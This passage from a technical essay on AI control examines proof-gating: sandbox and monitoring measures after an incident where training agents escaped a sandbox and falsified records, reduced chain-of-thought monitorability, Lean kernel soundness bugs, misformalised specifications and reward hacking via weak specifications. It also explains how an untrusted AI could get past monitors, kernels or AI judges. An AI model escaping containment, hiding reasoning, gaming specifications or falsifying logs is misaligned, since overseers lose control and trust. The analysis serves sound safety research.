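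OpenAI then replayed the recorded July activity through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company built the system after studying this incident.

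A new incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training exploited an incorrect network setting and gained limited internet access. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Containment failed again, but this time a second layer, the monitoring, detected the failure quickly. One detected incident doesn't show how many others the monitoring missed.

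In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. It also has its strongest models continually try to break out of the training systems. This is a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but it relies on those models trying their best.

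OpenAI has also built a central stop control. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that the software running a model must get permission from this control before the model responds. When someone stops a task, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. A monitoring model can also trigger the stop. If the control breaks down, it blocks all requests, a rule that OpenAI applied first to research on its most advanced models. The control is therefore fail-secure in Lampson and colleagues' sense. But someone or something must first notice a problem, and in September that took up to 15 minutes.

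In July, the same group of agents got around the isolation and falsified some of the records, so a reviewer should not treat containment and logging as independent safeguards.

### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Much of this monitoring depends on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

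When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's technical documentation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

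OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

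That last result is hard to interpret alongside the first. Fewer flags may mean that Astra behaves better, but if the flags depend on reading its chain of thought, they may also mean that it reveals less there. An evaluation based only on Astra's actions, not on what it wrote about its plans, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Anyone maintaining a trust list therefore needs to measure B₂ again for every new untrusted model. Suppose that, in the audit example, a new model's bad outputs reached the auditors 30% of the time instead of 60%. The chance of a catch would fall from 48% to 24%, even though the trusted model, the auditors and the procedure had not changed. Nobody would notice this from the daily results, because better behaviour would also lead to fewer detections.

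### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results.) OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

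Several of OpenAI's guidelines match items on the control list. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where nobody can edit them later, and attacking the sandbox and every service a model could access during training. OpenAI also says developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds beyond which work must stop. It advises against giving the automated graders that assign rewards access to a model's chain of thought, because the model might then learn to evade monitoring.

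The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a deployed model would need a separate argument. They are also only instructions, so to support B₂ or B₄ a developer would have to add results, such as the number of staged break-ins that the sandbox stopped or the share of planted flaws that the monitor flagged, and say who devised the break-ins or flaws.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further around the beginning of December, proposing shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model exceeds a limit. OpenAI proposes that the criteria for the first limit focus on monitorability, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves enforcement open. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity,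 a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its published values come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

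## What proof-gating trusts: the proof checker

AI control depends on how often models and people notice a flaw. Proof-gating replaces their judgement with a program, called the kernel, that accepts or rejects a proof. In the conditional claim for the archive program, assumption A₁ was that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. Even a perfect kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one users needed, which depends on the formal specification.

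### Why a small kernel can check a large prover

Finding a proof may take weeks of search by people or by a very large AI model, but checking one is mechanical. In the proof assistant Lean, a proof is an expression, and the theorem is the expression's type, much as the number 3 has the type "whole number". For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If *f* is such a function and *a* is a proof of A, then

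*f* : A → B and *a* : A give *f*(*a*) : B,

so *f*(*a*) is a proof of B. If *a* proves something else, the expression makes no sense and the kernel rejects it. The kernel repeats steps of this kind until it has the type of the whole expression, which it compares with the theorem.

A proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces proofs that a small, separate program can check. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who started Automath, an early system for checking mathematics by computer, in the late 1960s. The program that finds the proof then doesn't need to be small or reliable. Lean users mostly work with tactics, which are programs that build proofs. As Lean's developers point out, a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because the kernel still checks the result. The kernel checks an untrusted AI's proofs in the same way,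 but an AI, unlike a faulty tactic, might search for bugs in the kernel.

The kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean, but it still has to process definitions of new data types, decide whether two different-looking expressions are equal, and calculate with large numbers. Several of the faults found in 2026 were in the code for these tasks.

Testers usually demonstrate a soundness bug with a proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof. Every other statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts such a proof would also accept a proof that the archive program is safe, whatever the program does.

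### Lean's ladder of checks

Lean's reference manual describes four checks of increasing strictness. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

This is sensible even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a research system whose model learned to pass a program verifier by inserting an assumption that lets it prove anything.

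The weakest check is a pair of blue tick marks that the editor shows next to a theorem. They mean the kernel accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The ticks rule out an unfinished proof of that theorem and accidental bugs in tactics. But they still appear if the theorem relies on another theorem whose proof is missing, and they depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the imported libraries. In September 2026, Trail of Bits published a screenshot of the ticks beside a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company came across the underlying mismatch, outside the kernel, while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

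A user can also have Lean list every axiom behind a theorem, that is, every statement Lean accepts without proof. Only three standard axioms should appear. A missing proof anywhere in the chain shows up as an extra axiom, and so does any assumption an author has added. The list doesn't protect against library authors who set out to bypass the kernel.

The list of axioms also shows when a proof uses native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result as part of the proof. This is faster than calculating inside the kernel, but it adds the compiler and parts of the library to the trusted computing base. Listing the axioms would probably have exposed the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Since version 4.29, Lean's main tools for native evaluation add a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reviewer can see which results depend on compiled code. Serious projects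 use native evaluation. Philipp notes that when AI agents proved parts of Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt correct in Lean, part of the checking depended on the compiler.

A tool called lean4checker reads the proofs Lean stored on disk and checks them with the kernel again. This catches errors in Lean's record of what the kernel accepted, as well as code that adds a theorem without submitting it to the kernel. But the tool assumes the stored files are well formed, so an attacker who can craft a malformed file may defeat it.

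Lean runs tactics as ordinary code while it builds a proof, and that code can do whatever the user's account allows. A determined attacker could take over the machine during the build, and after that no check run on that machine could be trusted.

The strictest check, comparator, addresses this by separating the theorem from the proof. A person writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox and exports it to a plain format. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the proved theorem matches the one in the challenge file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. It can also run nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Lean's developers consider comparator necessary only when the risk is high. Their manual originally gave proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes as examples,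 and later added unaligned AI.

The manual for Lean 4.32 lists five assumptions that remain even after a proof passes comparator:

1. Lean's logic is sound.
2. Comparator itself works correctly.
3. The sandbox is secure.
4. No implementation bug affects all the kernels in use at the same time.
5. The theorem in the challenge file contains no human error and does not mislead its readers.

The older edition had the correctness of Lean's own kernel in place of item 4, because comparator could not yet run a second one.

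The logic is probably the safest of the five. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that the logic of Lean 3, the previous version, is consistent if ordinary set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets is too. The 2026 faults were in the programs that implement the logic.

A trust manifest would need more detail than these five items. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* also says that everything the challenge file imports must be trustworthy, and that the user must not have compiled the untrusted proof on the same machine beforehand. The sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware. Nanoda is optional and is switched off in the sample configuration, so anyone who copies the sample trusts a single kernel.

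Many users settle for less strict checks. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, a checking service for Lean, relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly so that it can work at scale. The company refers people with untrusted code to stricter tools. In the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of Lean's discussion forum, one participant recommends running comparator even on proofs that the user has already compiled, with a challenge file written afterwards. That is reasonable advice for mathematicians checking their own work, but in proof-gating it would give up much of the protection, because the untrusted code would already have run on the machine.

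### The false proofs of 2026

In late December 2025, Jason Rute wrote on the same forum that AI systems had so far rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look believable. He thought comparator was at best in beta (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers for proofs of False. In about 72 hours, with tips from experts, Claude found seven in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, a Lean kernel written in Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

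That clean record lasted four months, until 22 July, when Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug in the official kernel. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It mattered only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was safe from it. Malicious code running there already has simpler ways to cheat.

Comparator was vulnerable to the next bug. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Kumar's file had no visible gaps, and the official kernel accepted it because the code that handles certain data types was missing a check.

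On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. This account comes from a post-mortem on the website of Leonardo de Moura, who launched the Lean project in 2013. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes it at length.

Three more bugs that allowed a proof of False became known in August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them using the company's internal models, and Lean's developers fixed them in version 4.33.1 on 21 August. Two were in the kernel, one in how it stores the results of earlier comparisons and one in how it recognises propositions. The third was in the memory management of Lean's runtime.

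The same release requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Older versions have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases, and some of Lean's official Linux releases used one of those versions. The manual's five assumptions name neither the runtime nor the arithmetic library, so a trust manifest for Lean's official kernel should name both. Lean's developers have also added defensive checks. For example, the kernel now verifies some rules that it generates itself and previously accepted without checking.

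The five soundness bugs found in about a month were existing faults that have since been fixed, so they do not mean that Lean had become less reliable. But they show that the clean result in March proved little. Later searches with newer models found bugs that the March search had missed, so a reviewer should assume that more remain.

### Whether independent kernels protect users

De Moura's answer to kernel bugs is to have several kernels. Two programmers who implement the same logic separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a false proof that gets past one kernel should fail in the other. Lean (2026) argued in a June presentation that anyone can build a kernel, and that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

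The bugs of July and August are a good test of the argument, leaving aside the one that did not affect comparator:

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | Did nanoda stop the false proof? | Was lean4lean affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on data types (July) | An up-to-date version did, a week-old version did not | Yes, because its code for this part is a port of the official kernel's |
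| Stored comparisons (August) | Yes | Not reported |
| Recognising propositions (August) | No | Lean's developers believe not |
| Memory management (August) | Yes, because it does not use Lean's runtime | Not reported, but it is written in Lean |

An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped the false proofs in three of the four cases. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and all four are bugs that people found by attacking the official kernel. If the rate held more generally, requiring both kernels would cut the chance of a false acceptance to about a quarter of what it is with the official kernel alone. That reduction is well worth having, but it is far smaller than two truly independent checkers would achieve.

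The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture raises another difficulty, because nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug. The week-old version of nanoda accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug of its own. Let F₁ be the set of false proofs that the official kernel accepts, and F₂ the set that nanoda accepts. A gate that requires both kernels accepts only the false proofs in

F₁ ∩ F₂.

An honest mistake that falls into F₁ will almost never also fall into F₂, unless the kernels share a bug. But someone who knows a bug in each kernel may be able to write one proof that uses both, as Lean's developers acknowledge in the release notes for version 4.32.2. Against an adversary, a second kernel may do no more than raise the number of bugs needed from one to two.

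De Moura concludes in the post-mortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. That was true in the days after Kumar published the proof, because nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before the official kernel's bug was reported. Before that fix, the newest versions of both kernels presumably had their bugs at the same time, so updating would not have helped and nothing would have warned a user.

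Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the official kernel, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available. If the model did see the report, public bug reports can help an untrusted AI attack any kernel that its users have not updated.

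The number of available kernels also overstates how independent they are. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs Lean kernels on test proofs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, in languages from Rust to COBOL, and tested them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while nine other entries accepted at least one. But some of the 36 are closely related. For example, the official kernel appears twice, in its stable and nightly versions. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes one Rust kernel as "not a nanoda fork", meaning that its author did not start from nanoda's code.

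The Arena's tests are public, so a developer can keep repairing a kernel until it passes them all. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a kernel is free of the faults the tests check for, but much weaker evidence that it is free of faults nobody has found yet.

Kernels that share no code can still contain the same error if their developers share a misunderstanding. In January 2024, a developer announced an external checker for Lean 4 on the forum, together with a draft book on how to write one. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, had supported the work, according to the Zulip Chat Archive (2024). Such a guide makes it easier to write new kernels, but an error in it could spread to every kernel based on it.

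Another approach is to prove a kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a kernel written in Lean so that people could prove properties of it. The kernel ran 20% to 50% slower than the official one and could check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. A full correctness proof would move trust from the kernel's code to a description of Lean's logic, much as Granite's proof did for a processor design. Some other checker would still have to accept that proof. The July bug shows why the proof would be worth having. Lean4lean had the same bug because it used the official kernel's method.

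### Verifiers that rely on solvers

Lean's kernel is small enough for other people to write their own version, but many program verifiers rely on much larger software. Verus, the tool that Philipp used for Rust programs, translates a program and its specification into logical questions about whether the program could violate some part of the specification. It passes these questions to a solver called z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" every time, meaning that no violation exists, Verus accepts the program. Without further checks, the trusted computing base includes both the solver and the translation. Researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3 alone.

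If a solver has to deliver a certificate, a small program can check its answer, as the de Bruijn criterion requires. But the small program can also be wrong. Philipp tested widely used tools against verified checkers and other independent references, and found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers:

| Tool | Defect | State by 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-check (checker) | Accepted a final step whose stated reasons did not lead to a contradiction | Someone had already reported it and proposed a fix |
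| lrat-trim (checker) | Accepted a false proof that misused one type of input statement | Maintainer confirmed it, and the development version does not have it |
| drat-trim (checker) | Misread certain numbers and accepted a false proof as a result | No answer from the maintainers |
| z3 (solver) | Gave wrong answers to some questions about finite sets in its default settings, and about integer division in others | Maintainers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix |
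| clasp (solver) | Reported no solution to a problem that has two, and a wrong optimum | Fixed |
| Boolector and Bitwuzla (solvers) | Both interpreted the same construct in a way that contradicts the standard | Fixed in a newer Bitwuzla, while Boolector's developers have archived it |
| Sundance (solver) | Produced valid proofs of a different problem from its input | Maintainers planned a fix |

Bitwuzla was developed from Boolector and had the same error, so comparing their answers would not have revealed it.

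Sundance ignored commands that limit where an assumption applies, so it solved a different problem from the one in its input. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, which was valid for the problem Sundance had solved. A gate therefore has to read the original problem directly and compare it with the one in the certificate. Comparator does the same when it matches a proved theorem against the challenge file.

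A certified answer can still be misleading if the translation is wrong. Philipp knows of three bugs in the front end of the Verus version he used, the part that reads a program and starts translating it. Each lets an ordinary program pass with a false claim. z3's answer is correct and its certificate is valid, because the error happened before z3 ran. Certifying the solver therefore removes z3 from the trusted computing base but leaves the front end in. For his own checkers, Philipp guards against such bugs with a second check that does not use Verus.

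His verified checkers rejected every bad certificate in these tests, a better record than Lean's kernel had in 2026. But their task is simpler. In the simplest certificate format, each step names the earlier statements that justify it, so the checker doesn't have to search or process data types or general programs. Also, no one has reported attacking these checkers with models as strong as those OpenAI used against Lean. Still, when a property fits such a simple format, a gate can rely on a checker that is much easier to get right.

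### The five questions applied to the kernel

The untrusted AI writes the proof, so it chooses nearly everything that reaches the kernel. Restricting its attempts to pass the gate does little if it can practise on its own copy of the kernel, so containment must also stop it from running one elsewhere.

A failure of the proof checker is hard to notice because users see the same verdict whether or not the proof is valid. The false proofs about Fermat's Last Theorem and the Collatz conjecture attracted attention because mathematicians know how hard these problems are. A false proof that the archive program stays inside its folder would surprise nobody, since everyone expects a correct program to have such a proof.

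The kernel's main strength is that it can be tested against known answers. A kernel that accepts a proof of False has a fault, so nobody needs to judge whether the proof is subtly wrong. AI systems can therefore search for such proofs automatically, and developers can keep each one as a permanent test. There is no comparably clear standard for judging a human auditor's decisions.

A second kernel can also check the proof, although shared bugs and combined attacks weaken this check. Its value depends partly on what happens when the two kernels disagree. A gate that treats disagreement as an ordinary rejection lets the AI try again with a different proof. It would be safer to pause while a person finds out why they disagreed. Some disagreements will be harmless. For example, the Lean Kernel Arena has 30 borderline test proofs for which either verdict is acceptable.

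Repair is fast once someone reports a bug, and the fix for the July bug took an hour. Rechecking is fast too. In the Arena, the official kernel checks all of mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, and nanoda does so in about 16. The operators of a gate can therefore recheck a large collection of proofs on the day of a fix, if they have kept the proofs and recorded which kernel versions accepted them. But if a false proof has already let a harmful change into the archive program, rechecking only shows them that they should remove it, and the change may have been running on users' machines since the gate accepted it.

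## What proof-gating trusts: the formal specification

Even if the kernel accepts only valid proofs, the archive program can still be unsafe. Assumption A₂ was that the formal specification rules out everything users would call writing outside the folder. The kernel can't check this, because its inputs don't include what a statement's author meant.

A better checker would not solve the problem. To compare a statement with its author's intention, a program would need the intention written in mathematical form, and that would be a second specification, which could be wrong in the same ways as the first. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that faces this difficulty when translating mathematical documents into Lean. If a formal statement differs from the source text, the system can require a Lean proof that the statement implies another one closer to the text. But Lean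 can't check whether that other statement matches the text either, so the system leaves the comparison to an audit that relies on a language model.

A misformalisation is a formal statement whose meaning differs from what its author intended. Under proof-gating, it can cause a false acceptance even when the kernel checks the proof correctly.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers from smallest to largest. An obvious specification is that the output is always in order:

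for every list *x*, if *y* = sort(*x*), then *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ whenever *i* < *j*.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order. The proof is very short, and a correct kernel accepts it.

The specification lacks a link between the output and the input. Requiring both lists to have the same length is not enough, because a program could then turn [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. Requiring the same values as well is still not enough, because it could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3]. The missing condition is that every value occurs equally often in both lists:

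for every list *x* and every value *v*, count(*v*, sort(*x*)) = count(*v*, *x*).

The empty-list program now fails because, for *x* = [3] and *v* = 3, the count is 1 in the input and 0 in the output. This one counterexample shows that the program has no valid proof.

Together, the two conditions rule out every wrong answer, because a given collection of numbers can be put in order in only one way. A reviewer can also ask for a proof of this, namely that any two outputs meeting both conditions for the same input are equal. Such a proof is a much stronger check than trying to think of another bad program, because it covers all of them.

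### Four faults

A specification usually says that if the input meets certain assumptions, the program guarantees a certain result. Each part can be wrong, and the specification can also fail to mention something that matters. Sorting gives an example of each fault:

| Fault | Example | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous statement | The guarantee covers only lists with more than five entries and fewer than three | Accepts any program |
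| Statement too weak | The output must be in order | Accepts the empty-list program |
| Wrong assumption | The input contains no repeated values, although real inputs do | Accepts a program that drops repeats |
| Missing assumption | The specification covers decimal numbers but does not exclude the special value "not a number", which is not ≤ anything | Rejects every program |
| Property left out | The output must be the right list, but nothing limits what else the program does | Accepts a program that sorts correctly and also deletes a file |

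The table lists missing and wrong assumptions in separate rows because they have opposite effects. Dropping an assumption makes a claim stronger. If the stronger claim is false, no program can pass. This wastes work, but people soon notice. Adding an assumption or weakening the guarantee makes the claim easier to prove, and nobody gets a warning. A reviewer concerned with safety should therefore worry most about specifications that are too easy to meet.

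Vacuous statements are rarely as obvious as the one in the table. Zhao and colleagues found a subtler one in a translated exercise about two rearrangements of a set. In the original, the two rearrangements never move the same element, and applying one after the other puts everything back. The Lean version replaced the first condition with the assumption that exactly one of the two moves each element. If one rearrangement undoes the other, they must move the same elements. The assumptions can therefore never hold together, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion.

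A missing property is the hardest fault to find by reading, because the text that the reviewer compares with the formal statement may omit it too. For example, users would object to a program that unpacks nothing or one that fills their disk with junk inside the chosen folder, but both would meet the archive program's specification without violating the safety claim.

### How often people write the wrong statement

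Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where reviewers can compare each formal statement with a written original.

The most careful study is probably *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). Over ten months, mathematicians experienced in Lean wrote formal versions of the main results of 50 recent papers from a leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth, looking for missing assumptions and wrong edge cases, and then had Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 again search in turn for misformalisations. The models found nothing significant in 32 statements and mistakes in the formalisation of 11, so at least 22% of the statements were still wrong after expert review.

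In the other 7, the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption. These omissions were mostly trivial. One theorem, for example, bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0. Any expert would assume that ℓ is at least 2, but a formal statement has to include that condition.

The team fixed all the mistakes before releasing the dataset, and nobody has found another since. The sample was relatively easy, though, because the team began with the simplest statements, and Lean's mathematical library already contained every definition needed for 36 of the 50.

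Browning and colleagues also counted corrections in Formal Conjectures, a public library of open problems stated in Lean. By 2 October 2026, the library held 3,604 statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations, or about 14 fixes per 100 statements. This ratio is not an error rate, because one fix may correct several statements, one statement may need several fixes, and some errors presumably remain.

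Older collections may be worse. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) reviewed miniF2F, a set of 488 competition and textbook problems used to test AI provers. They found 16 formal statements that nobody could prove, 88 that were simpler than the original, and 81 that were much simpler. If these groups do not overlap, they make up 38% of the set. The formal and informal statements did not match for more than half of the problems, when mistakes in the informal versions are also counted.

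Of those 185 faulty formal statements, 169 made the problem easier, which is the dangerous kind of error. AI provers benefited from these errors. Goedel-V2, for example, proved 31 of the 36 much-simplified statements in one half of the set, but only 19 after the researchers restored the original difficulty. Some of the simplifications may have been deliberate, since competition problems often ask for an answer and a formal theorem has to state one. Even those would be faults in a gate meant to test the original problem.

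Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and a machine could certify the problem in 398 of them, for example by producing a counterexample or showing that a theorem was vacuous. The others are less certain, since an automatic check can flag harmless code. The researchers also found that faults can raise or lower a prover's score.

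AI systems that write formal statements make such mistakes too. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean. Their own agent, which could read Lean's error messages and try again, produced 198 translations that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these, and a majority of three human reviewers agreed that 54 of the 67 were wrong. At least 27% of the compiled translations therefore differed in meaning from the textbook statements. Most of the agent's gain in compiled translations came from responding to error messages, but nearly half of that gain did not pass the judges.

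That agent was built on GPT-5.2, and newer models seem to do much better. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% of the statements for each, compared with 21% for its own translations without tools. Two AI models reviewed the 54 translations it rejected and classified only 4 as real errors. But one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, so it helped to review its own work, and the review didn't cover errors in the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

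It is unclear how well these rates carry over to software. A specification for a sorting program needs far less mathematics than a theorem from the *Annals*, but the theorem has a precise original to translate, while the requirements for a program may exist only in people's heads. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed research on AI agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. They rated the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very low in certainty, so better studies may produce quite different figures.

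### How many wrong statements AI judges miss

If people miss mistakes, another AI model could compare each formal statement with its source. Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The simple way to check a Lean statement against its source text is to show a model both and ask whether they agree. A structured audit makes it harder to overlook a difference. Before the model sees any Lean code, it breaks the source text into objects, assumptions and claims. It then pairs each part with the corresponding part of the Lean statement and grades each match from 0 to 3. Ordinary code checks this record and gives the whole statement the lowest grade of any part. If the source assumes *x* > 0 and *x* < 1 but the Lean statement contains only *x* > 0, then *x* < 1 has no match, and the code records an omission.

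They ran both methods on 300 statements, half of which experts had originally labelled as wrong. The researchers also checked all the labels again under a stricter criterion, which raised the number of wrong statements to 206:

| Labels | Method | Wrong statements missed | Correct statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Direct question | 27 of 150 (18%) | 8 of 150 |
| Original | Structured audit | 19 of 150 (13%) | 39 of 150 |
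| Stricter | Direct question | 75 of 206 (36%) | 0 of 94 |
| Stricter | Structured audit | 46 of 206 (22%) | 10 of 94 |

The stricter labels changed 56 statements from correct to wrong, but 36 of these are equivalent to the source by an argument that isn't obvious at a glance, so accepting one would do little harm. The stricter labels also favor the audit, which was built around the same criterion. But even under the original labels, the better method missed about one in eight wrong statements.

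Zhao and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because a rejected statement only has to be translated again. If the audit misses a wrong statement, other theorems may build on it, and no later step in their system checks it again.

Zhang and colleagues report an error rate that looks much lower. People checked the paper's two AI judges on 59 cases from another AI system and agreed with the judges on 54. Of the 46 translations that the judges accepted, people rejected 2, or about 4%. But this is a share of the accepted translations, most of which were correct. Only 6 of the translations that compiled were wrong according to the human majority, and the judges accepted 2 of those 6. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the human reviewers disagreed with each other about one of the two. Still, the results show that a judge can look accurate mainly because the translator rarely makes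 mistakes.

The second judge added little. Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so requiring both removed only 17.

A judge can also become less reliable when a translator gets many attempts. In Ospanov and colleagues' review, an AI judge rated one translation model, Herald, about 97% accurate when it had 128 attempts per problem, while people rated it 66% accurate. With a single attempt, the judge's rating was slightly lower than people's on one half of the problems, at about 50% compared with 55%. The comparison is imperfect because, with 128 attempts, people checked only the first translation that compiled. But the researchers suspect that more attempts give the judge more chances to pass something wrong. An untrusted AI could therefore get a bad specification past an AI judge by submitting many drafts, even without trying to deceive it.

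### What training does to a weak specification

A weak specification does little harm if the programmer is trying to do the intended job. Someone who wants to sort a list won't write a program that returns nothing. A weak specification is more dangerous when a training process or an untrusted AI searches for whatever will pass the gate.

Suppose that 20% of a company's specifications are weak enough for a harmful program to pass. If an honest programmer accidentally writes such a program 1% of the time, about 0.2% of accepted programs will be harmful. If an AI looks for these weaknesses and exploits every one it finds, the figure can approach 20% with the same kernel and specifications.

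Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained a small language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model received a reward of 1 if its program passed the verifier, 0.1 if the program compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. Tan also withheld the reward if the model changed the specification or switched off verification. During training, the average reward on 265 tasks outside the training set rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

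Some of that improvement was not real. One task asked for a packing algorithm, but the specification required only that the result be at least zero. The model's program returned 0 every time and received the full reward. Tan calls this "specification hacking". The checks against tampering had kept the specification intact, but the specification itself was wrong.

In another task, the specification contained a function that calculated the required area of a farm, and the model's program just called that function. This defeated the purpose of the training exercise, but it isn't a false acceptance, because the program's output meets the specification.

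Tan found these cases by inspecting five tasks, so the thesis gives no estimate of how much of the reward came from weak specifications. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the quality of 2,334 tasks from a larger collection and kept 1,149 of them. Training on these tasks was much harder. The best average reward on tasks outside the training set was 0.247, and it later fell to 0.097. But the filter also removed the easiest tasks, so the lower scores do not show how many earlier successes depended on weak specifications.

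Training rewarded any program that passed, and returning 0 was easier than solving the problem. The model was small and had no plan to deceive anyone, but a more capable model could search the specification for the same kind of gap and use it to get a harmful program through a gate.

### The lean-zip case

Nobody needs to exploit a specification if it doesn't cover the faulty code at all. The lean-zip test of April 2026, in which Claude found one bug in the archive reader and another in Lean's runtime, gives an example. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip as a Lean version of zlib, a very widely used compression library. One of the main theorems they proved says that for any data *d* smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte) and any compression level *k*,

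decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

In other words, compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original.

On its own, this theorem is weaker than it looks. A pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way. The agents proved other theorems too, including facts about the compression format, but the proofs did not cover the whole program.

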